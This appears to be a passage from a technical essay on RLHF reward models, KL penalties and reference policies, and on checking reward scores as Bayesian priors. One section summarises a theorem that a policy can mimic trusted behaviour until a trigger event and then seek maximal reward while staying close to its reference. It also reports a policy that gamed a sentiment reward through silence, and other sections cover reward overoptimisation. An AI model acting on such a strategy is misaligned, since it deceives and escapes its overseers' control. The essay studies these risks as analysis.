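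Even the more varied ensembles had errors in common. A policy trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for quality, and lost their numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. All five members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so averaging could not remove them. An earlier paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), reached a more optimistic conclusion, but its labels came from a reward model instead of from people.

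In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) treat the reward models in an ensemble as independent draws from one training procedure. They prove that as the number of models $n$ grows, a policy trained on their average score performs more like one trained on the average reward that the procedure would produce over endless runs, with a difference that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging therefore cancels errors that vary between runs, but if the long-run average itself favours lists, the policy still converges on lists.

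### A reference policy that is too sure of itself

A reference policy can cause trouble by being too certain in situations it has never seen. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. They trained the reference policy on an expert's demonstrations, and the robot then learned by trial and error, with a KL penalty for departing from the reference. In each state, a neural network outputs the mean and variance of the reference's Gaussian distribution over actions.

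Developers usually fit this network by maximum likelihood. Near the demonstrations, the fitted variance reflects how much the expert's actions varied. Rudner and colleagues found that the variance fell almost to zero away from the demonstrations, where no data constrain it, so the reference's predictions were most confident where they had the least support.

The KL penalty takes that certainty at face value. If the policy's mean action is $\mu$ and the reference has mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the penalty includes the term

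$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

and the corresponding pull on an action $a$ is $(a-\mu_0)/\sigma_0^2$. Take an action 0.1 away from the reference's mean. With a variance of 0.01 the pull is 10, and with a variance of 0.001 it is 100. As the variance approaches zero, the gradient grows without limit and drags the policy towards actions that were only guesses.

To isolate this effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference's mean actions, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and changed only the variance. As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the gradients exploded and learning slowed or failed.

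Their repair replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from the similarity between a new state and the states in the demonstrations. Its variance is small near the demonstrations and grows with distance from them. They tested the Gaussian process on a simulated hand that had to open a door and was rewarded only for success. All the reference policies had the same mean actions, which alone opened the door about 80% of the time. With variances from neural networks, including two common methods for estimating uncertainty, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. With the Gaussian process's variance, they succeeded nearly 100% of the time. A minimum variance of about 0.01 didn't prevent the other policies' failures, because the variance needs to be large in unfamiliar states, not merely above zero.

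On a simulated running task, the Gaussian process also worked as well with one demonstration as with fifteen. It was slower, taking 47 seconds instead of 12 per round of training with 15,000 data points.

All of these experiments involve robots, whose states are fairly easy to compare. Similarity between prompts is harder to define, and a language model assigns probabilities to tokens instead of giving a mean and a variance. The results show that a reference policy's spread can matter more than the actions it favors, but they don't show that reference models in RLHF fail in the same way.

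### A reference policy that labels cannot outweigh

The influence of a frozen reference model with a fixed $\beta$ does not fade, however many preference labels the developer collects. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) works out how this affects minority preferences.

Suppose the goal is for a policy's answers to match the proportions in which people prefer them. The prompt asks for a drink suggestion, 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, and the reward model has learned this perfectly, so its odds in favour of tea are 1.5. If the reference model writes the coffee answer 99 times as often as the tea answer, the policy's odds in favour of tea at $\beta = 1$ are $1.5/99$, and it suggests tea about 1.5% of the time. More labels can't change this, because the reward model is already right.

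Changing $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem either. The policy suggests tea 37% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 97% at $\beta = 0.05$. Some value in between gives 60%, but a different pair of answers would need a different value. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL penalty with related measures of distance doesn't remove the bias. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy practically ignores one side.

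They found that the extreme case was common in two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they sampled two responses to the same prompt, the reference model usually gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one of them, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length probably explains part of the reference model's imbalance. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of 0.5, a response that is ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely. The policy might also suggest tea often while giving each exact wording a low probability. Comparing two exact responses may therefore exaggerate how far the policy underrepresents a point of view.

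Their first remedy was to drop the reference model and reward variety instead, which amounts to a uniform prior over all responses. OPT-1.3B trained this way produced gibberish, with a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely choices at each token) of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless, so a uniform prior over them is a strong assumption, like the uniform prior on differences between groups of parents. Their second version rewards variety only among responses that have reasonable probability under the reference model, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

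Whether the original behaviour is a bias depends on what the policy is for. Korbak defends the reference model as a source of information about what people want, and on that view the model should influence the answer.

### Staying close to a prediction

Safety is another argument for a persistent reference model, since a policy that must stay close to a trusted policy should avoid anything the trusted policy would never do. But a reference model is usually a prediction of how people write, so it only approximates a policy that anyone trusts. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to the approximation may not be enough to ensure safety.

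Suppose a trusted person never writes threats, but a model that predicts this person gives threats a probability of one in a thousand because it can't rule them out. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the person.

The paper's main theorem is about an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction. It assigns a prior weight to every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, halving the weight for each extra bit in the hypothesis's program. Each hypothesis has a variant with an added clause, which behaves the same way until some event happens and pursues the highest reward from then on. As long as the event has never happened, past behaviour fits both equally well. If the clause takes 20 bits to write, the variants keep about a millionth of the total weight, however long the predictor has observed the person.

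A policy that follows the person until the event and then pursues reward can therefore stay within a KL divergence of about 14 from the predictor over its whole lifetime. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for that divergence is at most about 1.4 points of reward. The exact bound depends on how briefly one can describe the event, the reward function and a number related to the reward the policy aims for, but not directly on the amount of training data. A larger dataset will already contain some of the simple events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this helps extraordinarily slowly.

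The theorem shows only that such policies exist within the budget, not that training would find them, and no real system is a Solomonoff predictor. Applying the theorem to safety also assumes that something new but easily described will happen, that the agent is capable enough to plan for nearly maximal reward, and that getting such a reward would be harmful.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral, an open language model, was the reference and also generated the student's replies. They capped the total KL divergence for a 256-token episode at 10 in some runs and 20 in others. The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, and once silence had become the pattern, Mixtral predicted more of it, so staying silent added very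 little KL divergence.

A KL limit of 10 allows behaviour to which the reference gives a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. An AI judge preferred the untrained model's transcripts 85% of the time with the limit of 10 and 89% with the limit of 20. The experiment shows a policy using up its KL budget early to switch to a simple pattern, here silence, that the reference then helps to sustain. Silence isn't catastrophic, and the experiment doesn't test whether reward-seeking plans are simple to describe.

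The robots had nearly the opposite problem, because their reference policies were too certain in unfamiliar states. The ideal predictor is suitably uncertain, and its uncertainty allows the policy to misbehave. A Gaussian process would likewise constrain a policy least far from the demonstrations. That was useful when the reward recorded whether the door had opened, but it could be dangerous with a learned reward that is wrong in unfamiliar situations. How wide a reference policy should be far from the demonstrations depends on how much one trusts the reward.

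Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help the rest of the time. If the truth is among those hypotheses, a policy close to this reference is at least as close to the trusted person's policy. They leave open how to build such a reference for a language model.

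### Why high scores disappoint

Training also favors responses that the reward model scores highly, and overestimates are common among these, so the model's errors on them are worse than average. Suppose the true quality of responses and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 responses then has an average score of 2.50 but an average true quality of 1.25. With 1,000 responses, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. In both cases, half of the top response's score is error on average, even though the model's errors average zero over all responses.

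In this example, more selection still improves true quality, but by less than the scores indicate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that more selection can also lower quality. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model instead. They treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. When they optimised against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

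If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score from picking the best of $n$ responses is approximately

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

For reinforcement learning, the last $d$ becomes $\log d$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. In the best-of-$n$ case, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

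Independent normal errors can't produce this decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range that labelers saw, but the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond it.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. One pass over four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one didn't change it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training earlier and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

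Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores, and finds that it fits well. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that lowering $\beta$ magnifies overestimates of reward exponentially, because the ideal policy weights them like any other reward. An overestimate of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds by 1.6 at $\beta = 1$ and by 148 at $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ also reduces the influence of errors in the reference model.

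### How far the labels can take a policy

If reward models improve with more comparisons, the penalty should be able to relax as comparisons accumulate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate by how much. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and provides no information about the others, so no policy can do better than pick the best of those $2M$. A limit $K$ on the KL divergence restricts the choice in a similar way. Together these give

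$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and proxies of up to four billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$, even when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form remains a little uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under both.

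Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL limit grow in line with $\log(pM)$, so doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.69 to it. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 6.4 to 12.6. With normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1, the ideal policy has a KL divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)$, so $\beta$ would fall from 0.28 to 0.20. Under this rule the reference model's influence does shrink toward zero as data accumulates, but 500 times as much data reduces $\beta$ by less than a third. These figures apply to ideal policies and to picking the best of many responses. A developer couldn't simply copy them for reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found moves much further from the initial policy for the same improvement.

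### Repeated rounds

Which responses people compare also matters. A developer can collect new labels on the current policy's responses, fit a new reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small language models. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of people.

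In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive, at least when each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, although most of the improvement came in the first three and a little overoptimisation remained.

The best results came from training each reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model. Training on only the newest labels, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave worse results. Continuing from the previous round's policy did worst. Once such a policy had learned to exploit a reward model, it did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights helped on average, but the worst runs still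 did not recover.

In Bayesian terms, pooling and restarting means using one prior and counting every label once, while continuing from the last policy means using the previous round's posterior as the new prior. With exact calculations and conditionally independent data, the two methods would give the same result. But a trained policy reflects the first reward model's mistakes as well as the evidence that model learned from, and its outputs have usually become less varied. If the next reward model also learns from the first round's labels, those labels are counted twice.

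Errors compound when each round uses the previous policy as its reference and the reward models repeat the same mistake. With $\beta = 1$ and training that reaches the ideal policy, overrating a response by 1 point in every round multiplies its odds by 55 after four rounds, compared with 2.7 after one. If the errors are instead independent between rounds, with a standard deviation of 1, they partly cancel. Over four rounds, their total has a standard deviation of 2, while a true advantage of 1 point per round adds up to 4. New labels on the current policy's responses can reduce the error further, because they concentrate on whatever the last reward model overrated.

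Gao and colleagues had used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. Splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds should raise the final gold score by $b\,d\log k$, so the second round adds $0.69\,b\,d$, the third $0.41\,b\,d$ and the fourth $0.29\,b\,d$. Wolf and colleagues observed a similar levelling-off, but the derivation assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, which was the least successful option in their experiments.

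They also tried averaging the reward models from different rounds. With reward models of 70 million parameters, the average was no better than the newest model alone, but with 160 million parameters it did almost as well as pooling the labels.

The labels in these experiments were correct by definition, since they came from the same model that provided the gold scores. Human labels can be wrong in the same way every time. If labelers always prefer a confident tone, each round of labels will contain the same mistake, and neither pooling nor averaging will remove it. Gao and colleagues list this mismatch between labels and what people really want as a separate source of overoptimisation that their experiments leave out.

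### When the two components disagree

Errors in the reference model and the reward model can also cancel each other. Suppose the reference model gives a bland answer three times the correct odds. If the reward model scores that answer 1 point too low, the policy at $\beta = 1$ gives it only 1.1 times the correct odds. If the score is 1 point too high, the factor is 8.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reward error has so much more effect that the reference model's error hardly matters in either case.

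The two components' errors are less likely to cancel when the components have a common origin. If both inherit a preference for bland answers from the same base model, their errors multiply in the policy.

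## Whether the name matters, and what to check

Errors that a reward model shares with other components are hard to find even when people look for them. Calling the model's scores "prior knowledge" might discourage people from looking.

### The laundering argument

A critic could argue that calling a reward model a prior hides the fact that its scores are open to dispute. "Prior knowledge" suggests something that people have already established, so the name could lead readers to accept the scores without questioning them.

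Few people deny that the scores can be disputed. Korbak and colleagues point out that most RLHF studies used labelers only from the United States, or only from the United States and Southeast Asia. Labelers agreed with the researchers who hired them 77% of the time in one study and 63% in another. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is problematic to speak of a ground truth for the reward model at all.

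Readers differ on whether the name "prior" suggests something established. Statisticians tend to regard the prior as the part of an analysis that most needs defending, so the word is more likely to warn them than reassure them. Oke (2026), in *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, calls it well known that Bayesian results are sensitive to biases in their priors.

"Prior knowledge", however, suggests that the rewards are correct, because in ordinary English nobody can know something false. The derivation of MaPPO's loss begins with "assume we have prior knowledge of rewards", and Lan and colleagues add that this knowledge can come from an oracle, such as a trained reward model. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions in one step, and people writing proofs usually assume its answers are correct. Lan and colleagues also call the reward gap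 a calibration term. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, but here the word refers to a number that multiplies part of a loss.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes several ways researchers misuse terms. One is giving a new technique a name with appealing everyday connotations, which readers may then accept without argument. Another is using an established technical term loosely. For example, "deconvolution" originally meant reversing an operation called convolution, but now often refers to a different operation. "Prior" fits the second habit better, since it had a precise meaning before anyone applied it to reward models.

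They also criticise "mathiness", which is mixing formal and informal claims in a way that makes weak arguments look technically deep. Their examples include the paper that introduced Adam, a very widely used training algorithm. The paper contains a theorem about a simpler class of problems than the ones people use Adam for, and the proof later turned out to be wrong, although Adam works well. Similarly, MaPPO may be a useful change to a loss with a derivation that doesn't explain why it is useful.

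### Do names change how people judge research?

The laundering argument also needs an empirical premise, that readers scrutinise the scores less because of the name. The evidence for this is thin.

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a researcher hopes a program does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his example of a researcher who may mislead many people, "most prominently himself", by calling a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". Mitchell argues that such terms, even when meant as shorthand, can mislead the public and unconsciously influence experts. This is plausible, but neither McDermott nor Mitchell tested it.

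Lipton and Steinhardt recount that when Lipton was a doctoral student, a more experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations because they tend to convince reviewers of its depth. They also discuss batch normalisation, a technique for training neural networks. Its inventors attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift" without specifying how to measure this, and a later paper described the supposed problem as "well-known". A speculative explanation became accepted fact here, though we can't tell how much the name contributed.

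In at least one relevant experiment, reported in 2012, the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts, one of which had an extra sentence containing a meaningless equation. On average, people rated an abstract more highly when it included the equation. But those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not, and they most resemble the reviewers of machine-learning papers. The experiment also tested an equation, whereas the laundering argument is about a word.

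Nobody seems to have tested whether the word "prior" itself reduces scrutiny, although it would be fairly easy. Organisers could give each reviewer one of two versions of the same paper, one that refers to prior knowledge and one that refers to a weight computed from reward scores. They could then count how many reviewers in each group ask where the scores came from. Until someone does this, the claim that the word reduces scrutiny is a reasonable guess.

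McDermott suggested renaming a program's main loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands something. If we rename MaPPO's reward gap G0034, the benchmark results don't change, and it still makes sense to push less hard against a response that is nearly as good as the winner. But the multiplication no longer seems to follow from probability theory. Renaming the reference model in Korbak and colleagues' account changes much less, because their formula for the best policy holds whatever its parts are called.

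### The formula is there to read

One reply to the laundering argument is that the word "prior" can't hide much when the formula is printed next to it. Readers can see that MaPPO multiplies the loser's term by the gap, and they can ignore the word if they dislike it.

This is a good reply, but it only helps readers who work through the formula. Lan and colleagues' prior exceeds 1 whenever the policy makes the loser more likely than the reference model does, although they write that it always lies between 0 and 1. The formula is within a few lines of that claim, so a reader can find the problem by trying a positive reward for the loser, but only if they think to try one.

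A formula also doesn't show where its inputs came from. The symbol for the reward gap looks the same whether the scores come from a careful survey or from a model whose training data isn't listed.

### Where the warnings appear

Another reply is that it is hard to accuse researchers of hiding a problem they disclose in their own papers. Lan and colleagues warn in a section on broader impacts that reward models may encode biases, and Korbak and colleagues discuss biased reward models at length under limitations.

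These warnings matter most if they affect the claims made earlier, and in Korbak and colleagues' paper they largely do. The central result holds for any reward function. But they treat the reward as the evidence, not the prior, and "evidence" sounds even more reliable than "prior". They also describe aligning language models with human preferences as a Bayesian inference problem. This goes further than the result, which concerns a reward function, and their limitations section explains why a reward function may not represent what people prefer.

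MaPPO calls its reward model a prior, but its formula doesn't account for how reliable that model is. If it did, an unreliable reward model would have less influence than a reliable one, just as a wide Gaussian prior has less influence than a narrow one. Suppose a reward model scores every response at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. The highest and lowest of eight such scores differ by 0.78 on average, so MaPPO would treat most of these pairs as clear wins and penalize the losing responses almost as hard as DPO does.

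Lan and colleagues also make their theoretical claims without stating the condition that the scores be right. They say that MaPPO prevents overconfidence by "grounding optimization in the reward-based prior", but this would help little if that prior were random. In their discussion of limitations, they suggest that experts might design other prior functions for particular domains. This treats the shape of the function as the open question, but the scores that go into it are at least as doubtful.

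A single sentence in the derivation would be enough to state that the gap is only as good as the reward model and that the method doesn't adjust for this. Authors wouldn't have to repeat the caveat in every paragraph.

The laundering argument is therefore only partly right. There is no good evidence that the word "prior" makes readers less critical, and the formulas are public. But a developer who uses the word may not do the checks that statisticians apply to priors.

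### What a drug regulator asks

Clinical trials are a useful comparison because a company that wants to sell a drug has an interest in a favourable prior. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), gives non-binding recommendations to companies that want a Bayesian analysis to provide the main evidence for a drug. The agency published it for comment in January, and a trade newsletter from June, Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), still described it as a draft.

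In one of FDA's examples, the final-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, formally incorporated data from an earlier trial of the same product. In another, analyses of two diabetes drugs for children used results from adults. FDA's reviewers noted that type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children, but judged the underlying disease similar enough for the adult data to be relevant.

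*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) says companies should define success explicitly, justify their priors, and make their computations transparent enough for regulators to review. They should also work out in advance, often by simulation, how their design would perform, including how often it would declare a useless drug effective. *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that companies must show that using earlier data won't bias the results. The FDA guidance has separate sections on measuring a prior's influence and on sensitivity analysis.

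Oke recommends translating a prior into equivalent data, then examining the source of those data as critically as the study's own data. Oke also wants informative priors to be based on published empirical research, since a single expert's opinion may be unrealistic.

Nobody has to satisfy a regulator of this kind before training a policy on somebody else's reward scores, and requiring it would be excessive for many uses. But most of the checks take little effort, and each has a counterpart for reward models.

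### Simulating labels before collecting any

In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws values of the unknown from the prior, uses the likelihood to simulate data from each, and considers whether the simulated data look realistic. A prior on adults' heights that often produced people four metres tall would fail.

A developer can check a reward model by sampling pairs of responses to their own prompts, scoring them, and using the Bradley–Terry formula to simulate how two labelers would vote on each pair. If the prior has a width, the developer first draws each pair's reward gap from the corresponding bell curve. The simulated labelers should agree with each other about as often as real labelers do.

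Suppose the scores in most pairs differ by about 3 points. Under the formula, 95% of labelers would prefer the higher-scoring response, and two labelers would agree 91% of the time. The contractors for InstructGPT agreed 72% of the time. Unless the new pairs are much easier to judge than theirs, the scores are too far apart. Dividing all the scores by about 1.9 would lower the simulated agreement to 72% without changing which response in a pair scores higher, but it would shrink the gaps that a method like MaPPO uses.

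### When labels contradict the prior

Once real labels arrive, the developer can check whether they are surprising given the prior. In 1980, George Box proposed calculating how probable the data were under the prior and likelihood together, and suspecting the model if that probability is very low. A low probability doesn't show whether the prior or the likelihood is wrong. In 2006, Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov proposed checking the likelihood first, then testing the prior using only the summary of the data that bears on the unknown quantity.

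The earlier example of 100 votes on one pair shows why this is worth doing. A reward model put response A ahead by 0.04, and 70 of 100 labelers preferred A. With a prior of width 0.1, the MAP estimate of the gap was 0.19, which corresponds to 55% of labelers preferring A. Before the vote, this prior predicted about 51 votes for A, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so a result at least as far off as 70 had a probability of less than one in a thousand. The prior and the votes contradicted each other, and Bayes' rule combined them into an estimate that neither supports, but this conflict can't be seen from 0.19 alone.

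With a width of 1, the same reward model predicts 51 votes with a standard deviation of about 21, so 70 votes would not be surprising. The conflict is about how much certainty the developer attached to the score.

Evans and Moshonov would use the number of votes to check the prior here. Other features of the data help check the likelihood. If nearly all the votes for A came from one labeling company and nearly all the votes for B came from another, the assumption that labelers are independent would be doubtful, and the developer should fix that before concluding that the prior is wrong.

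Few pairs get 100 votes, so a more realistic test is to collect one label for each of a thousand new pairs, group the pairs by the reward model's predicted probability, and compare the predictions with the votes in each group. If the higher-scoring response wins only 60% of the time where the model predicts 90%, the prior is too confident on those pairs. The developer then has a disagreement to investigate, but not proof that the labelers are right, since they may be rewarding a confident tone.

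### Changing or removing the prior

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors to see whether the conclusion changes. Oke also recommends a reference analysis that leaves out the informative prior. Lan and colleagues do provide a reference analysis, since DPO uses the same pairs without the reward gaps.

Their comparison of four reward models also comes close to a sensitivity analysis. The results are clearest for Llama 3 8B, which scored 10.9 on AlpacaEval and 10.2 on Arena-Hard before training.

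| Reward model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, MaPPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 29.5 | 32.7 | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| URM | 25.6 | 27.8 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| ArmoRM | 12.7 | 16.7 | 8.1 | 16.4 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 11.2 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 16.1 |

MaPPO beats DPO in every row, whichever reward model is used, but the quality of the resulting policy depends heavily on the reward model. DPO with FsfairX does far better than MaPPO with ArmoRM, and ArmoRM does barely better than RM-Gemma-2B, which is near the bottom of the leaderboard. For a developer who wants a good policy, the choice of reward model matters more here than whether to use its reward gaps, partly because the reward model also determines which responses are winners and losers.

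Developers can run a version of this check that needs less compute before they train a policy. They take 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, use two reward models with different base models to pick the best response, and count how often the picks differ. If the picks often differ, the policy's behaviour will depend on the choice of base model, which the developer may have made only because that model was popular.

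### Checking provenance

FDA reviewers could decide whether adult data were relevant to children because they knew which adults had taken which drug. The corresponding record for a reward model would list the base model, the preference datasets with their sizes and filters, who or what compared the responses, and the instructions given for comparing them.

With the record, a developer can search the reward model's training data for the prompts they plan to use, including close paraphrases, and compare the model's accuracy on prompts it has seen with its accuracy on others. If it picks the labelers' choice 85% of the time on familiar prompts and 65% on new ones, its scores on the familiar prompts partly repeat old labels. Without a record, the developer can still test the model on prompts that people wrote after its release, which it can't have learned from.

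The developer can also estimate how many new labels the reward model is worth, in the spirit of Oke's advice to translate priors into data. They train small reward models from scratch on increasing numbers of their own users' labels until one predicts held-out labels as well as the downloaded model. If that takes 2,000 labels, the downloaded model is worth roughly 2,000 labels for this purpose, even if it learned from 800,000. The measure is rough because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. But it gives the developer some basis for choosing how much to discount old judgements, since a power prior requires a discount but doesn't determine it.

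### Correcting the scores instead of trusting them

Sometimes a developer doesn't need a prior. *Prediction-Powered Inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, explains how to combine many machine judgements with a few human ones so that the result stays valid even if the machine is badly wrong. The basic idea is to use the human labels to measure the machine's average error and subtract it.

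Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's answers to the old policy's. Let $f$ be 1 when a reward model prefers the new answer and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ record a person's choice in the same way. With $N$ prompts that only the reward model has judged and $n$ that both have judged, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)$$

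The first term is the reward model's own answer, and the second is the correction.

Suppose the reward model prefers the new policy on 62% of 10,000 prompts. On another 400 prompts, it prefers the new policy 61% of the time, while people prefer it 54% of the time. The reward model overestimates the new policy's win rate by 7 points on average, so the corrected estimate is 55%. The uncertainty in this estimate depends on how much the reward model's error varies between prompts. If it disagrees with the human choice on 80 of the 400 prompts, the variance of the difference between their choices, $y - f$, is $0.20 - 0.07^2$, or about 0.195. Dividing by 400 and adding a small term for the reward model's 10,000 judgements gives a standard error of 2.3 points.

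| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 62% | 61% to 63% |
| 400 human labels alone | 54% | 49% to 59% |
| Corrected | 55% | 51% to 59% |

The reward model alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval estimates how often the reward model prefers the new policy, not how often people do. The corrected interval is a little narrower than the one from the human labels. It is as precise as an interval from about 490 human labels, so the 10,000 machine judgements improve precision as much as about 90 more human labels would.

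That is a modest gain, and a poor reward model would make the estimate less precise. If the machine judgements were coin flips, the correction would add noise and make the interval wider than the one from human labels alone. PPI++, a later refinement, avoids this by multiplying every $f$ by a factor estimated from the data, which is close to zero when the machine judgements are useless. In this example the best factor is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 54.6% with the precision of about 610 human labels. The developer can therefore learn from the labels how much weight to give the reward model, which MaPPO's formula does not allow.

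By contrast, a developer who counted each machine judgement as one earlier vote, and so used a prior worth 10,000 votes, would get an estimate of 61.7%. The 400 people would barely affect it. Discounting the prior would help only if the developer chose a suitable discount.

The example assumes that the 400 prompts are a random sample from the same population as the 10,000. If the developer sent people only the prompts on which two reward models disagreed, the simple correction would be biased. The example also assumes that the reward model wasn't trained on these 400 labels, and that the votes are independent, with one randomly chosen labeler per prompt. The method estimates how labelers vote, so it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

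It is also designed to estimate quantities such as a win rate, not to supply a reward for every response. The developer can't tell from the average correction of 7 points which of the reward model's scores are wrong. If the developer then trains the policy further against the same reward model, training will favor responses that the model overrates, so the old correction will be too small and the developer will need a new sample of human labels.
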